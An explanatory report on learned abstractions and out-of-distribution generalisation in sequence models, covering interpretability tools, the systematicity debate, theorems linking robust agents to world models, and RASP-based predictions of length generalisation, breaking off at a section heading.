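# How learned abstractions help sequence models generalise beyond their training data, and when they fail

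## What a learned abstraction is, and what counts as new data

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in items in order, such as words, game moves or coordinates, and usually learns by predicting the next item. Large language models are the best-known kind. After training, a sequence model often handles inputs that were not in its training data, but sometimes fails on others that look almost the same. A common explanation is that success depends on whether the network has formed a learned abstraction, which is an internal state that stands for the underlying rule or concept. A model with such a state should have little trouble with new inputs that follow the same rule. A model may instead rely on a shortcut, meaning a rule that gives right answers on the training data but not on the task in general, and it should then fail wherever the shortcut stops working.

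### How a sequence model computes

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. After training, the weights stay fixed. The network's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input, so they change from input to input.

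Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes its input through a stack of layers, and at each position in the text it keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers known as the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the update as

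$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The first added term comes from the layer's attention heads. An attention head compares the current position with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies information across in those proportions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of the word "bank", which picks up "water", "mud" and "fish" from the surrounding text and so comes to mean the side of a river. The second term comes from a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms each position separately.

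### One training set, several solutions

Sequence models are trained to predict the next item, but very different computations can meet that objective. For example, a network could add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 by storing all 100 × 100 = 10,000 sums in a table. Or it could use the procedure children learn at school: add the units, write down the last digit, carry 1 if the total reaches 10, and do the same in the next column to the left. Both methods give the same answer to every one of these sums, so we can't tell from its answers to them which method the network uses.

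The table has no entry for 347 + 285, and it would need a million entries to cover every pair of numbers up to 999. The same procedure still works: 7 + 5 gives 2 and a carry, 4 + 8 + 1 gives 3 and a carry, and 3 + 2 + 1 gives 6, so the answer is 632.

Testing on two-digit sums kept out of training can reveal that a model has only memorised its training sums, but it can't show whether the model can add longer numbers. A table of 8,000 training sums fails on the 2,000 held out. A network that had learned one adder for the units column and a separate one for the tens would pass, because its training included every pair of digits in both columns. It would still fail on three-digit sums, because it would have no adder for the hundreds column.

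Philosophers call this situation underdetermination, meaning that more than one solution fits the data. Which solution a learner reaches depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some extrapolations over others. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner who hears that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. That single string supports both "3,4 -> 5", which continues along the number line, and "3,4 -> 3", which stays close to the characters of the original, so learners with different biases can make different guesses.

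### Abstraction as sameness across inputs

A learned abstraction is an internal state that takes the same value for inputs sharing a property or rule, whatever their surface details. For example, 45 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits add up to 10 or more, and a network that adds by the school method of carrying needs some internal state that takes the same value for all 45. An abstraction need not match anything that people have a word for. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts, and they explicitly allow for concepts that only a machine has. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, a 2026 paper that borrows its measures from neuroscience, similarly defines abstract representations as codes that separate the hidden structure of a task from its immediate sensory details.

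In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) measure the degree to which a model represents a feature the same way in different contexts. Their example uses objects that are squares or circles and red or blue. Subtracting the average activation vector for red circles from the average for red squares gives a direction in activation space along which shape varies. The same subtraction for blue objects gives a second direction. The abstraction score $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It equals 1 when shape has the same direction in both colours and 0 when the directions are at right angles.

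The score matters because it governs how well a shape classifier built on red objects works on blue ones. Under mild assumptions, the error rate is about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the blue squares' average and the blue circles' average, $\sigma$ is the spread of the blue objects along the classifier's direction, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d$ is four times $\sigma$, a score of 1 gives about 2% errors, a score of 0.5 gives 16%, and a score of 0 gives 50%, which is guessing. This is somewhat generous to the classifier, since the calculation first recentres the scores on the midpoint of the blue objects, and someone who meets blue objects for the first time may not know where that midpoint lies.

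### Readable, used, stable

Researchers have four main tools for finding such states. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a component or a direction to see what depends on it. Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the output towards a concept.

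The tools test for different properties, which are often confused. A concept can be decodable (a probe can detect it), causally used (the output depends on it) or stable (it keeps the same form when the inputs change), and having one of these properties does not guarantee the others.

Decodability is the easiest to show and the weakest. In a table network with one unit for each of the 10,000 sums, a probe with a weight for every unit could read off the carry perfectly once it had seen all the sums, but it could do the same for labels assigned by coin toss. The usual safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real property. Even a probe that passes this test may be reading information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the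 final layer identified the correct value in 73.9% of the cases where the model had just answered wrongly, compared with about 2% by chance.

A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the positions showing the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer. Interventions can also give misleading results. As Barez and colleagues point out, unchanged behaviour after an ablation does not prove that the model did not use the information, since a second copy or another pathway may have taken over, and a steering vector can produce the intended behaviour through mechanisms that have little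 to do with the concept.

The network with separate adders for units and tens shows why stability needs its own test. A probe can find a carry state in each column, and the answers depend on both states. Patching can test whether the columns share a code for "carry". If they do, writing the units column's carry into the tens column should raise the next digit by one, but there is no reason to expect this if the two codes are unrelated. Only a shared code could be reused in a third column. For predicting behaviour on new inputs, the useful finding is therefore that a state both affects the answer and keeps its form. Much published evidence establishes only one of these.

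Papers differ on whether their terms imply causal relevance. Barez and colleagues include it in their definition of a "feature", whereas Yang and colleagues use "abstraction" for the alignment of directions alone, whether or not anything downstream depends on it.

### What has changed in the new data

Data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that calling an evaluation OOD does not specify which mechanism changed. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023), for example, classes changes of subject area, biased datasets and deliberate attacks all as distribution shift.

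Statisticians sort shifts by what stays fixed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change, but the right answer for any given input does not. Under label shift, the mix of answers changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same. Under concept shift, the rule linking inputs to answers changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the most common mistake is to name the shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable.

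Sorting new data by type of distribution shift is too coarse for learned abstractions. Going from two-digit to three-digit sums and going from "47 + 38" to "forty-seven plus thirty-eight" are both covariate shifts, but a network may well handle one and fail on the other. It is more useful to name what changed in the input or the task.

| Shift | Example with addition | A solution that could pass in training and fail here |
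|---|---|---|
| New symbols | Letters stand for digits, with a key in the prompt | Facts tied to the particular digits |
| New combinations | 47 + 38, when training had both numbers but never this pair | A table of the pairs seen |
| Greater length | 347 + 285 | A separate adder for each column |
| New surface format | The same sum in words | A carry state that only numerals set off |
| Reversed correlation | In training, correct sums end in a full stop and wrong ones do not; in the test it is the other way round | Judging sums by the full stop |
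| New task | Say which of two sums is larger | A state that serves only for writing out digits |

Real tests often mix these. A longer input usually contains new combinations too, and a failure then has two possible causes.

### The dispute over systematicity

People were asking whether neural networks form rules or merely cover cases long before transformers existed. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. A symbolic system has this property almost automatically, because it represents the first sentence as a relation with two slots and two fillers, and it can reuse these to represent the second. A neural network need not have this property, because nothing forces it to represent "John", "Mary" and "loves" as separate reusable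 parts.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that the original argument was about explanation. They imagine a language with exactly four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A mind could store these as a list and make no mistakes, but the list wouldn't explain why every mind that speaks the language has all four and never just three. The addition table has the same defect, because it is complete only because somebody filled in every row.

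The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that a mind with rules over variables can apply them to any item, including one it has just encountered. Lake and Baroni (2017) tested this idea in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, and tested them on commands missing from the training set.

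How well the networks did depended almost entirely on which commands were left out of training. When a random fifth were held out, the best network got 99.8% right. When training included sequences of up to 22 actions and the test sequences had 24 or more, the best network got 20.8%. When "jump" appeared in training only by itself and the test used it in compounds such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2%, even though training had included many examples of "twice" with other verbs. Reporting just one of these figures as "accuracy on unseen commands" would be badly misleading.

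The network's activations are consistent with the last failure. In a network that had seen "run" in all its uses, the state for "run" was close to the state for "look" (cosine 0.73), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15. The network had no shared state for "verb" that included "jump". After training included 32 different compound "jump" commands, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 88.4%. This looks more like gradual coverage of cases than sudden learning of a rule.

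*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply to earlier work on SCAN, showed that the dataset does not necessarily test strong generalisation, so a high score may not demonstrate it. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that systematic behaviour and systematic representations are separate findings. A network may pass a badly designed test without structured representations, or it may have them in one part and still fail because another part interferes.

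The dispute is open partly because the two sides set different standards. Griffiths and colleagues compare networks with people, who also follow rules imperfectly, and conclude that the gap between them in compositional ability is smaller than ever. Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined a transformer that Lake and Baroni trained in 2023 on many small artificial languages and presented as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. On 100 new test strings, it was perfect on 51 and always wrong on 25. It could learn a rule for repeating something two to eight times, the range in its training data, but not one time or nine times. This is strong evidence against that network, but much weaker evidence against large language models, whose training has been far more varied.

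## Theorems on what generalisation requires

We can assume that a system succeeds on some set of new inputs and prove what it must contain, without testing any particular network. The resulting theorem holds for every architecture that meets its assumptions, so the main thing to check is how strong those assumptions are.

### Changed environments

Results about agents use regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best policy (a rule for choosing actions). If the best policy earns 10 on average and the agent's earns 9.5, its regret is 0.5. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent whose regret stays low across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model consists of a graph of which variables influence which, plus the probabilities of each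 variable's values given its direct causes. Correlations give the odds of rain when a barometer reads low, while a causal model also gives the odds after an intervention, which is a change from outside, such as somebody pushing the needle down by hand.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the new patients first. To keep making good decisions on this ward, and on wards with different treatments, the doctor has to know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

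The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has happened, that its decision does not affect the variables its reward depends on, and that the best decision varies with the environment. Its strongest assumption is that regret stays low after every local intervention on every variable, and after every random mixture of these interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as adding 1 to it.

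The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose action A is better after one intervention and action B is better after another. An observer offers the agent a mixture in which the first intervention happens with probability $p$ and the second happens otherwise, then gradually raises $p$. An optimal agent switches from B to A where the two actions have equal expected reward. A switch at $p = 0.25$ means that A's advantage after the first intervention is three times B's advantage after the second, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. With enough such comparisons, an observer who knows the reward function can work out the causal graph and its probabilities for all variables that influence the reward. The method fails only in a vanishingly small set of finely tuned environments. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion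 to it, and the recovered graph may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies after such changes.

The theorem does not imply that training will produce a causal model. Data on features and labels can determine how often they occur together without determining whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels. In that case, no learning method can guarantee low regret after every shift. The theorem also does not cover networks that cope with only a few kinds of shift. Richens and Everitt expect these networks to contain part of the causal model, but they do not prove it.

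### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, which can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. The agent counts as competent if it achieves every such goal with at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible probability. Anyone who can query its policy can then estimate each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

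$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and a perfect agent ($\delta = 0$), the bound is 0.1 at 51 sub-goals and 0.05 at 201. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the bound is 0.1 at 101 sub-goals, so even an agent that often fails at long tasks must have a fairly accurate model. But for a rare transition with $P = 0.01$, the bound at 51 sub-goals is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so even a perfect agent need not have learned that the transition ever happens.

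The proof again relies on forced choices. For example, a goal might let the agent aim for an action to work either at most 20 times in 50 tries or more than 20 times. A competent agent aims for the likelier outcome. An observer can move the threshold until the agent switches to the other outcome, which reveals the typical count and hence the probability that the action works.

An agent whose goals depend only on the state right after its next action needs no such model. It only has to rank its actions, and very different probabilities can give the same ranking. Richens and colleagues construct a myopic policy that stays optimal whatever value a given transition probability takes, so that value cannot be inferred from the policy's choices. Neither result covers a model that only predicts the next item, since it outputs probabilities and does not pursue goals. The theorem would apply to a language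 model working as an agent if it met the competence condition.

That condition seems stricter than it needs to be. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals of every length, which makes the bound useless. The average error of the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the goals got longer.

An agent needs more knowledge to generalise to new environments than to new goals. If two variables change at the same moment, the agent can plan for any goal using their joint probabilities, without knowing which influences the other. It needs to know the direction of influence once the environment changes through an intervention on one of them.

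### Agents that have to work out where they are

In both theorems the agent receives a description of what is new. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) instead considers an agent that knows its goal but has to infer from experience which environment it is in. The paper proves that if two environments require different actions in the same state, and a near-optimal agent has to pass through that state, the agent's memory on reaching it must differ between the two environments. The agent acts on its goal and its memory, so identical memories would lead to identical actions, which would be wrong in at least one environment.

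This shows that memory must separate the environments, but not that it contains a model of either. To show that it does, Yamin and colleagues also assume that memory suffices to predict the value of many short test goals. A decoder can then approximately recover the local transition probabilities. The assumption already contains much of the conclusion, because the value of each test goal is the expected value of some property of the next state.

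They tested the idea in a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork and the "up" and "down" controls are swapped in one of two environments. Agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of episodes, and an agent without memory in 19%. When agents first reached the fork, probes identified the environment no better than chance. On later visits, after the agents had tried one arm, the probes were at least 97% accurate for agents with memory and still at chance for the one without. Nothing in the corridor shows which environment the agent is in, so an agent that isn't told cannot be as close to optimal on its first arrival as the theorem requires. The experiment therefore supports the theorem's reasoning more than it tests its exact statement.

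### Why concept directions would be linear and orthogonal

A difference in memory could take any form. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, derive a specific geometry for one common set-up. A fixed encoder turns each input into a vector $z$, and a linear readout, which takes weighted sums of the vector's entries, classifies each concept. There are $k$ concepts with two values each, and training covers only some of the $2^k$ combinations. Uselis and colleagues require that

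- the readouts have room for every combination of values;
- readouts from any permitted training set classify all combinations correctly;
- readouts from different permitted training sets assign the same probabilities.

If gradient descent trains the readouts with the usual cross-entropy loss, these requirements force every vector to be a sum with one part per concept:

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}$$

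Here $u_{i,c_i}$ is the part for concept $i$ when its value is $c_i$. The direction $u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}$ must also be at right angles to the corresponding direction of every other concept.

An example with two concepts, shape and colour, shows why the angle matters. If each vector is the sum of a shape vector and a colour vector, the four combinations form the corners of a parallelogram. Suppose its sides are equal, its angles are 50° and 130°, and training covers three corners. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. If the middle corner of the three has the 50° angle, the shape boundary runs parallel to the colour direction, and the unseen corner falls on the correct side. If the middle corner has the 130° angle, the boundary is perpendicular to the shape direction, and the unseen corner falls on the wrong side. If the parallelogram is a rectangle,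 the unseen corner falls on the correct side whichever three corners training covers.

With an angle between 90° and 120°, all the choices would still give correct answers, but with different confidence. Exact orthogonality therefore comes from the requirement that the probabilities be identical, which is hard for a real system to meet. The general proof also depends on this requirement, which forces every training point onto the edge of the margin, so that changing one concept cannot change the score of another.

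In the same setting, the geometry is sufficient as well as necessary. A separate result shows that representing $k$ concepts requires at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each concept has.

Uselis and colleagues tested the prediction on vision embeddings from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, so evidence for it in language models must come from other work. Modelling each embedding as a sum of one vector per concept explained 40% to 60% of the variation, against 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between directions of different concepts was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Encoders whose embeddings were closer to additive also classified unseen combinations of concepts more accurately. These encoders generalise usefully even though their embeddings fall well short of the geometry the theorem requires. The theorem does not bound how far an encoder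 can depart from that geometry and still reach a given accuracy.

### Whether training reaches that geometry

Yang and colleagues, whose abstraction score measures how well a concept's directions agree across contexts, solve the training process exactly for a simple case. They take a two-layer network without nonlinearities and two binary concepts, and assume that the data are symmetric and that the readout is always at its best setting. The outcome depends on an interaction pattern that groups red squares with blue circles, and so works against a common direction for shape. Let $\nu_x$ be the strength of this pattern relative to that of shape in the inputs, and $\nu_y$ the same ratio in the training targets. The score ends at

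$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

If either ratio is zero, the directions end up parallel, as they do when labels name shape and colour separately. With ratios of 0.25 and 0.04, the score ends at 0.82, which would raise the 2% error rate in the earlier example to about 5%. Yang and colleagues note that $\nu_y$ can be substantial in next-token prediction, so we shouldn't expect perfect alignment there by default.

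The score can also rise above its final value during training and then fall back. When the initial weights are very small, it comes close to 1 and stays there for a long time, so a measurement taken then may make the abstraction look permanent even though further training would weaken it. Deeper networks reach a higher final score if the targets are more abstract than the inputs.

For very wide two-layer networks with either of two common types of nonlinearity, Yang and colleagues prove that applying the nonlinearity never raises a positive alignment score and generally lowers it. They tested this in Gemma 4, an open language model, by removing the nonlinearity from one block just before the measurement. Alignment rose for all 18 concepts they tried, each a translation between two languages. Probes also generalised slightly better, by about one percentage point on average.

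### Unseen symbols

A rule such as "the two symbols are the same" should hold whatever the symbols are. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) analyses classifiers that learn such rules from templates. For example, if the template for one class is $\alpha\alpha$ and the template for the other is $\alpha\beta$, CC should be in the same class as AA even if C never appeared in training.

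The theory covers one-layer transformers in which training changes only the final layer. It splits the learned classifier into an ideal part, which depends only on templates, and an error caused by symbols that happen to recur across training examples. If the ideal part's margin (its distance from a wrong answer) exceeds a bound on this error, the transformer very probably classifies a string of unseen symbols correctly.

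A larger vocabulary makes collisions rarer. Two examples with two symbols each share a symbol 38% of the time when the vocabulary has 10 symbols, and 4% of the time when it has 100. The pattern of collisions matters as well as their number. Guan and Bradic construct a case in which half of the pairs collide but the effects cancel exactly, so counting collisions would badly overstate the problem.

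Adding an abstraction to the input, such as a version of the problem with placeholders for names, can make things worse. The added tokens change the ideal margin, possibly for the worse, and create new interactions between examples. Guan and Bradic show that adding a small amount of abstraction improves the guaranteed margin only if the ideal margin grows faster than the bound on the collision error. This result concerns a guarantee, so actual accuracy could still rise when the guarantee weakens, but it does show that a more abstract input doesn't necessarily help.

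### Does extrapolation require a copy of the generating process?

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) makes the most sweeping recent claim, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes with a representation structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. Here, "structurally equivalent" means that the representation's parts and operations map onto those of the process and preserve its relations for every admissible input.

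Their main example is a network fitted to $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. It uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so its graph is a chain of straight segments. Inside the training range, many short segments approximate the curve well. Outside it, no data create further bends, so the last segment on the right continues roughly along the line $6x - 9$. At $x = 6$ the line gives 27 instead of 36, and at $x = 100$ it gives 591 instead of 10,000. More data or more units inside the range would not help. The same kind of network extrapolates almost perfectly when fitted to $|x|$, which consists of two straight pieces.

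In a further experiment, the target was $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin, and the networks computed $r$ exactly before applying a fitted function to it. Their error was 0.046 at unseen angles, about the same as on familiar data, but 4.88 at unseen distances, worse than the 2.42 of ordinary networks. Because $r$ is the same for all points at a given distance, it is an abstraction in this report's sense, though the designers built it in. It helped only where the fitted function received familiar values. A stable internal state is therefore not enough for extrapolation if the next computation has to handle new values.

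For part of this claim, Rocha and colleagues cite a proof by Xu and colleagues that ReLU networks approach straight lines in every direction from the origin. Their general criterion is not a theorem, as they acknowledge. If "generalises" means "is exactly right on every admissible input", the criterion is nearly true by definition, but it still depends on what counts as structurally equivalent. A program can square a whole number by multiplication or by adding odd numbers (3² = 1 + 3 + 5), and both methods are always right. If both count as structurally equivalent to squaring, the term adds little to "always gives the right output". If only one counts, the criterion is false, because the other also generalises.

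If "generalises" has its usual meaning of doing well on new data, the criterion is a conjecture, and GraIL is evidence against it. Rocha and colleagues describe GraIL as a network that reasons about unseen entities in unseen graphs, yet it scores its answers with a fitted approximation. They reply that its generalisation is graded and not exact, but this defends the criterion only if "generalises" means generalising exactly. They also limit the straight-line failure to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, whereas language models normalise their activations and output probabilities. Kang and colleagues, whom they cite, found that networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift towards a constant prediction instead.

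Rocha and colleagues list results that would refute their claims. One is a system that relies on a fitted approximation and still agrees exactly with a curved target on shifts chosen by an adversary. This would be hard to show, because no finite test could establish exact agreement. A more practical refutation would be a network whose performance on a process it cannot represent exactly keeps improving with more data or parameters, at a rate that does not shrink to zero.

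### Extraction and use

The agent theorems show that a model can be extracted from an agent, which is weaker than showing that the network computes with it. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses that model, for example to plan.

The extraction procedure would recover accurate transition probabilities even from a giant table that lists the best action for every goal and every history, although no entry contains a probability and looking up an action involves no prediction. The observer computes the probabilities by comparing choices across many goals. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a probe will find these probabilities in the activations from a single run, which has to settle only one choice. The theorem by Yamin and colleagues constrains the network's internals more directly, since it requires a difference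 in memory at a particular moment, but that difference may be only a label for the environment.

Researchers usually test whether a model uses an internal representation by intervening on its activations. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests can be circular as evidence for a world model, because an agent that responds competently to a change in its internal representation of the world already satisfies the conditions of the causal theorem. The objection is weaker when the test is used only to show that the output depends on a particular internal state.

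## Predicting which tasks extend to longer inputs

Researchers can often predict from the task itself whether a transformer will handle inputs that are longer than its training data but otherwise similar. Success on such inputs, called length generalisation, varies sharply between tasks that look about equally easy. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained small transformers to count from one number to another, for example from 2 to 5 by writing "2, 3, 4, 5". Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly over sequences of 100. Other models, trained to say whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s, did no better than chance on strings five or more symbols longer than any in training.

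### Programs that mirror attention

Zhou and colleagues explain the difference with RASP, a programming language from Weiss and colleagues' *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program takes in a sequence and returns one of the same length. Some instructions change each item separately, as a multi-layer perceptron does. Others, like an attention head, compare each position with the earlier ones, select those that meet a condition, and average some value over the selection. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has the same number of layers however long the input is.

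Zhou and colleagues use a restricted version, RASP-L, which leaves out operations that a transformer would struggle to learn, above all arithmetic on position numbers. A program may step from one position to the next but may not halve a position number to find the middle of the input. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to extend to longer inputs if one short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the data but fails on other inputs. When every training sequence had the same length, for example, the counting models did not extend at all.

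A model's ability to copy strings longer than those it was trained on can depend on whether symbols repeat. A model that is copying "a c d b" and has just written "c" can find "c" in the original and write the symbol after it. Researchers call an attention head that does this an induction head. In "a b a a", the letter "a" is followed by "b" in one place and "a" in another, so the model has to track its place in the string, which requires arithmetic on positions. Models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly when no symbol repeated, but with an alphabet of only two symbols, they failed on strings longer than those in training.

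In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) doubt that having a short program makes a task easy to learn. They expect a large, randomly initialised transformer to mix many computations chaotically until it finds by chance one that improves its predictions. Zhou and colleagues' conjecture was also hard to refute, because they classed a task as hard when they could not write a short program for it, and someone else might find one.

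### MAJORITY and PARITY

C-RASP, a variant that Yang and Chiang (2024) introduced in *Counting Like Transformers*, is precise enough for proofs that no program exists. A C-RASP program counts the positions so far at which some condition holds, adds and compares such counts, and combines the yes-or-no results. MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether a string has at least as many 1s as 0s, takes three lines:

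$$\begin{aligned} C_1(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\; Q_1(j) \\ C_0(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\; Q_0(j) \\ M(i) &:= C_1(i) \ge C_0(i) \end{aligned}$$

Here $Q_1(j)$ is true if the symbol at position $j$ is a 1, and $\#[j \le i]$ counts the positions up to $i$ where this holds. The answer is the value of $M$ at the last position. The string 10110 has three 1s and two 0s, so the answer is yes. A transformer can do the same with an attention head that weights all positions equally. The head's output gives the share of 1s, and the next step checks whether this is at least half. Neither step depends on the length of the string.

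PARITY, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s is even, has no C-RASP program, as Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. On strings that contain only 1s, a program that does no counting always gives the same answer. If a program counts how often simpler conditions hold, and each condition's answer becomes constant once the string is long enough, then each count eventually either stays fixed or rises by one with every further symbol. Any sum or difference of these counts then changes at a constant rate and can cross a threshold at most once, so the program's own answer also becomes constant. The same reasoning covers any number of levels of counting. But the correct answer to PARITY never becomes constant, because it flips with every additional 1.

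An extended C-RASP also lets programs look back a fixed distance or check where a position falls in a fixed cycle, such as odd and even. A program could then solve PARITY on strings of 1s by checking whether the last position is even. The proof rules this out by surrounding each 1 with the same long block of 0s. Every 1 then has the same neighbours and falls at the same point in the cycle, so a program can't use the extra operations to tell the 1s apart, and the straight-line argument applies again.

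Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. The models generalised to the longer inputs on MAJORITY but not on PARITY. They also tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers can in principle represent all 17, but the models generalised to longer inputs only on the 13 with C-RASP programs.

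One of the failures is on a task that looks trivial. Given a string of the letters a, b and e, the model must say whether the last letter other than e was a b. Counting the letters doesn't reveal which came last. The experiments used model settings that had already worked on strings of up to about 100 symbols, so the successes show that some configuration extends to longer strings, but a typical one may not.

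### A procedure for regular languages

Each of these 17 cases needed its own program or proof. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. It starts from all the distinct effects that strings can have on the states of the machine and tries to account for them with whole-number counters, adding one counter at a time. If the counters account for every effect, the language has a C-RASP program. If some effects remain and no further counter helps, it has none. The running time is polynomial in the number of distinct effects.

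The procedure separates languages that look almost identical. The language of all strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" has a C-RASP program, but the language of all strings built from "ab" and "aabb" does not. In the first language, the number of a's minus the number of b's is positive inside an "ab" block and negative inside a "bbaa" block, and further counts show the position within the block. In the second, the difference is 1 after both "a" and "aab". Another "a" may follow "a" but not "aab", and no combination of counts reliably distinguishes the two cases.

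Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested models on 125 regular languages, with training strings of up to 50 symbols and test strings of up to 500. After each symbol, the models had to give the state of the automaton that recognises the language. They had no position encodings (vectors that mark each item's position). They answered at separators between the symbols, so they could not simply read off the latest symbol. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but collapsed soon after length 50 on the others. The researchers chose the settings that did best on the longest strings and plotted the best run for each language. This overstates typical success but makes the failures more convincing, since even the best run failed.

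### A guarantee for an idealised learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues also prove that an idealised learner must generalise to longer inputs if the task has a program in the extended C-RASP. The learner receives the right output for every input up to length $n/2$. It then picks a transformer that has room for $n$ items and reproduces all these outputs, with a complexity score within $1/n$ of the lowest any such transformer can have. The score adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the strength of attention that depends on position alone. For each task with such a program, once $n$ exceeds some length $N_0$, every transformer the learner picks is right on all inputs up to length $n$.

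The proof works because a transformer that runs the right program has a bounded score at every length, so the learner chooses among only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some finite length, and training inputs of that length rule it out. The penalty on attention by position is needed because links between distant positions have no effect on short inputs, so fitting those inputs can't correct them.

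Real training uses only a sample of inputs and adjusts weights step by step, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also does not show that transformers must fail to extend to longer inputs on every task without a C-RASP program. For two such tasks, addition and copying with repeated symbols, Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that the complexity score must keep growing with length. These limits also depend on the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that run the same layers more times on harder problems, and these extended to longer inputs better than the alternatives on copying, PARITY and addition.

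The original guarantee assumes a fixed vocabulary. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends it to C\*-RASP, which can test whether two symbols match even if neither appeared in training, and applies it to checking whether a sequence of actions reaches a goal. Suppose the actions put coloured balls into an empty bag or take them out. If the rules allow adding a colour only when it is absent and removing it only when it is present, the colour is in the bag exactly when its additions outnumber its removals. A transformer can learn to check such plans at any length under the idealised conditions. If the rules also allow actions that change nothing, the transformer has to find the last action that affected the colour. This is equivalent to the earlier task of finding the last letter, so the guarantee no longer holds.

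### How long the training inputs must be

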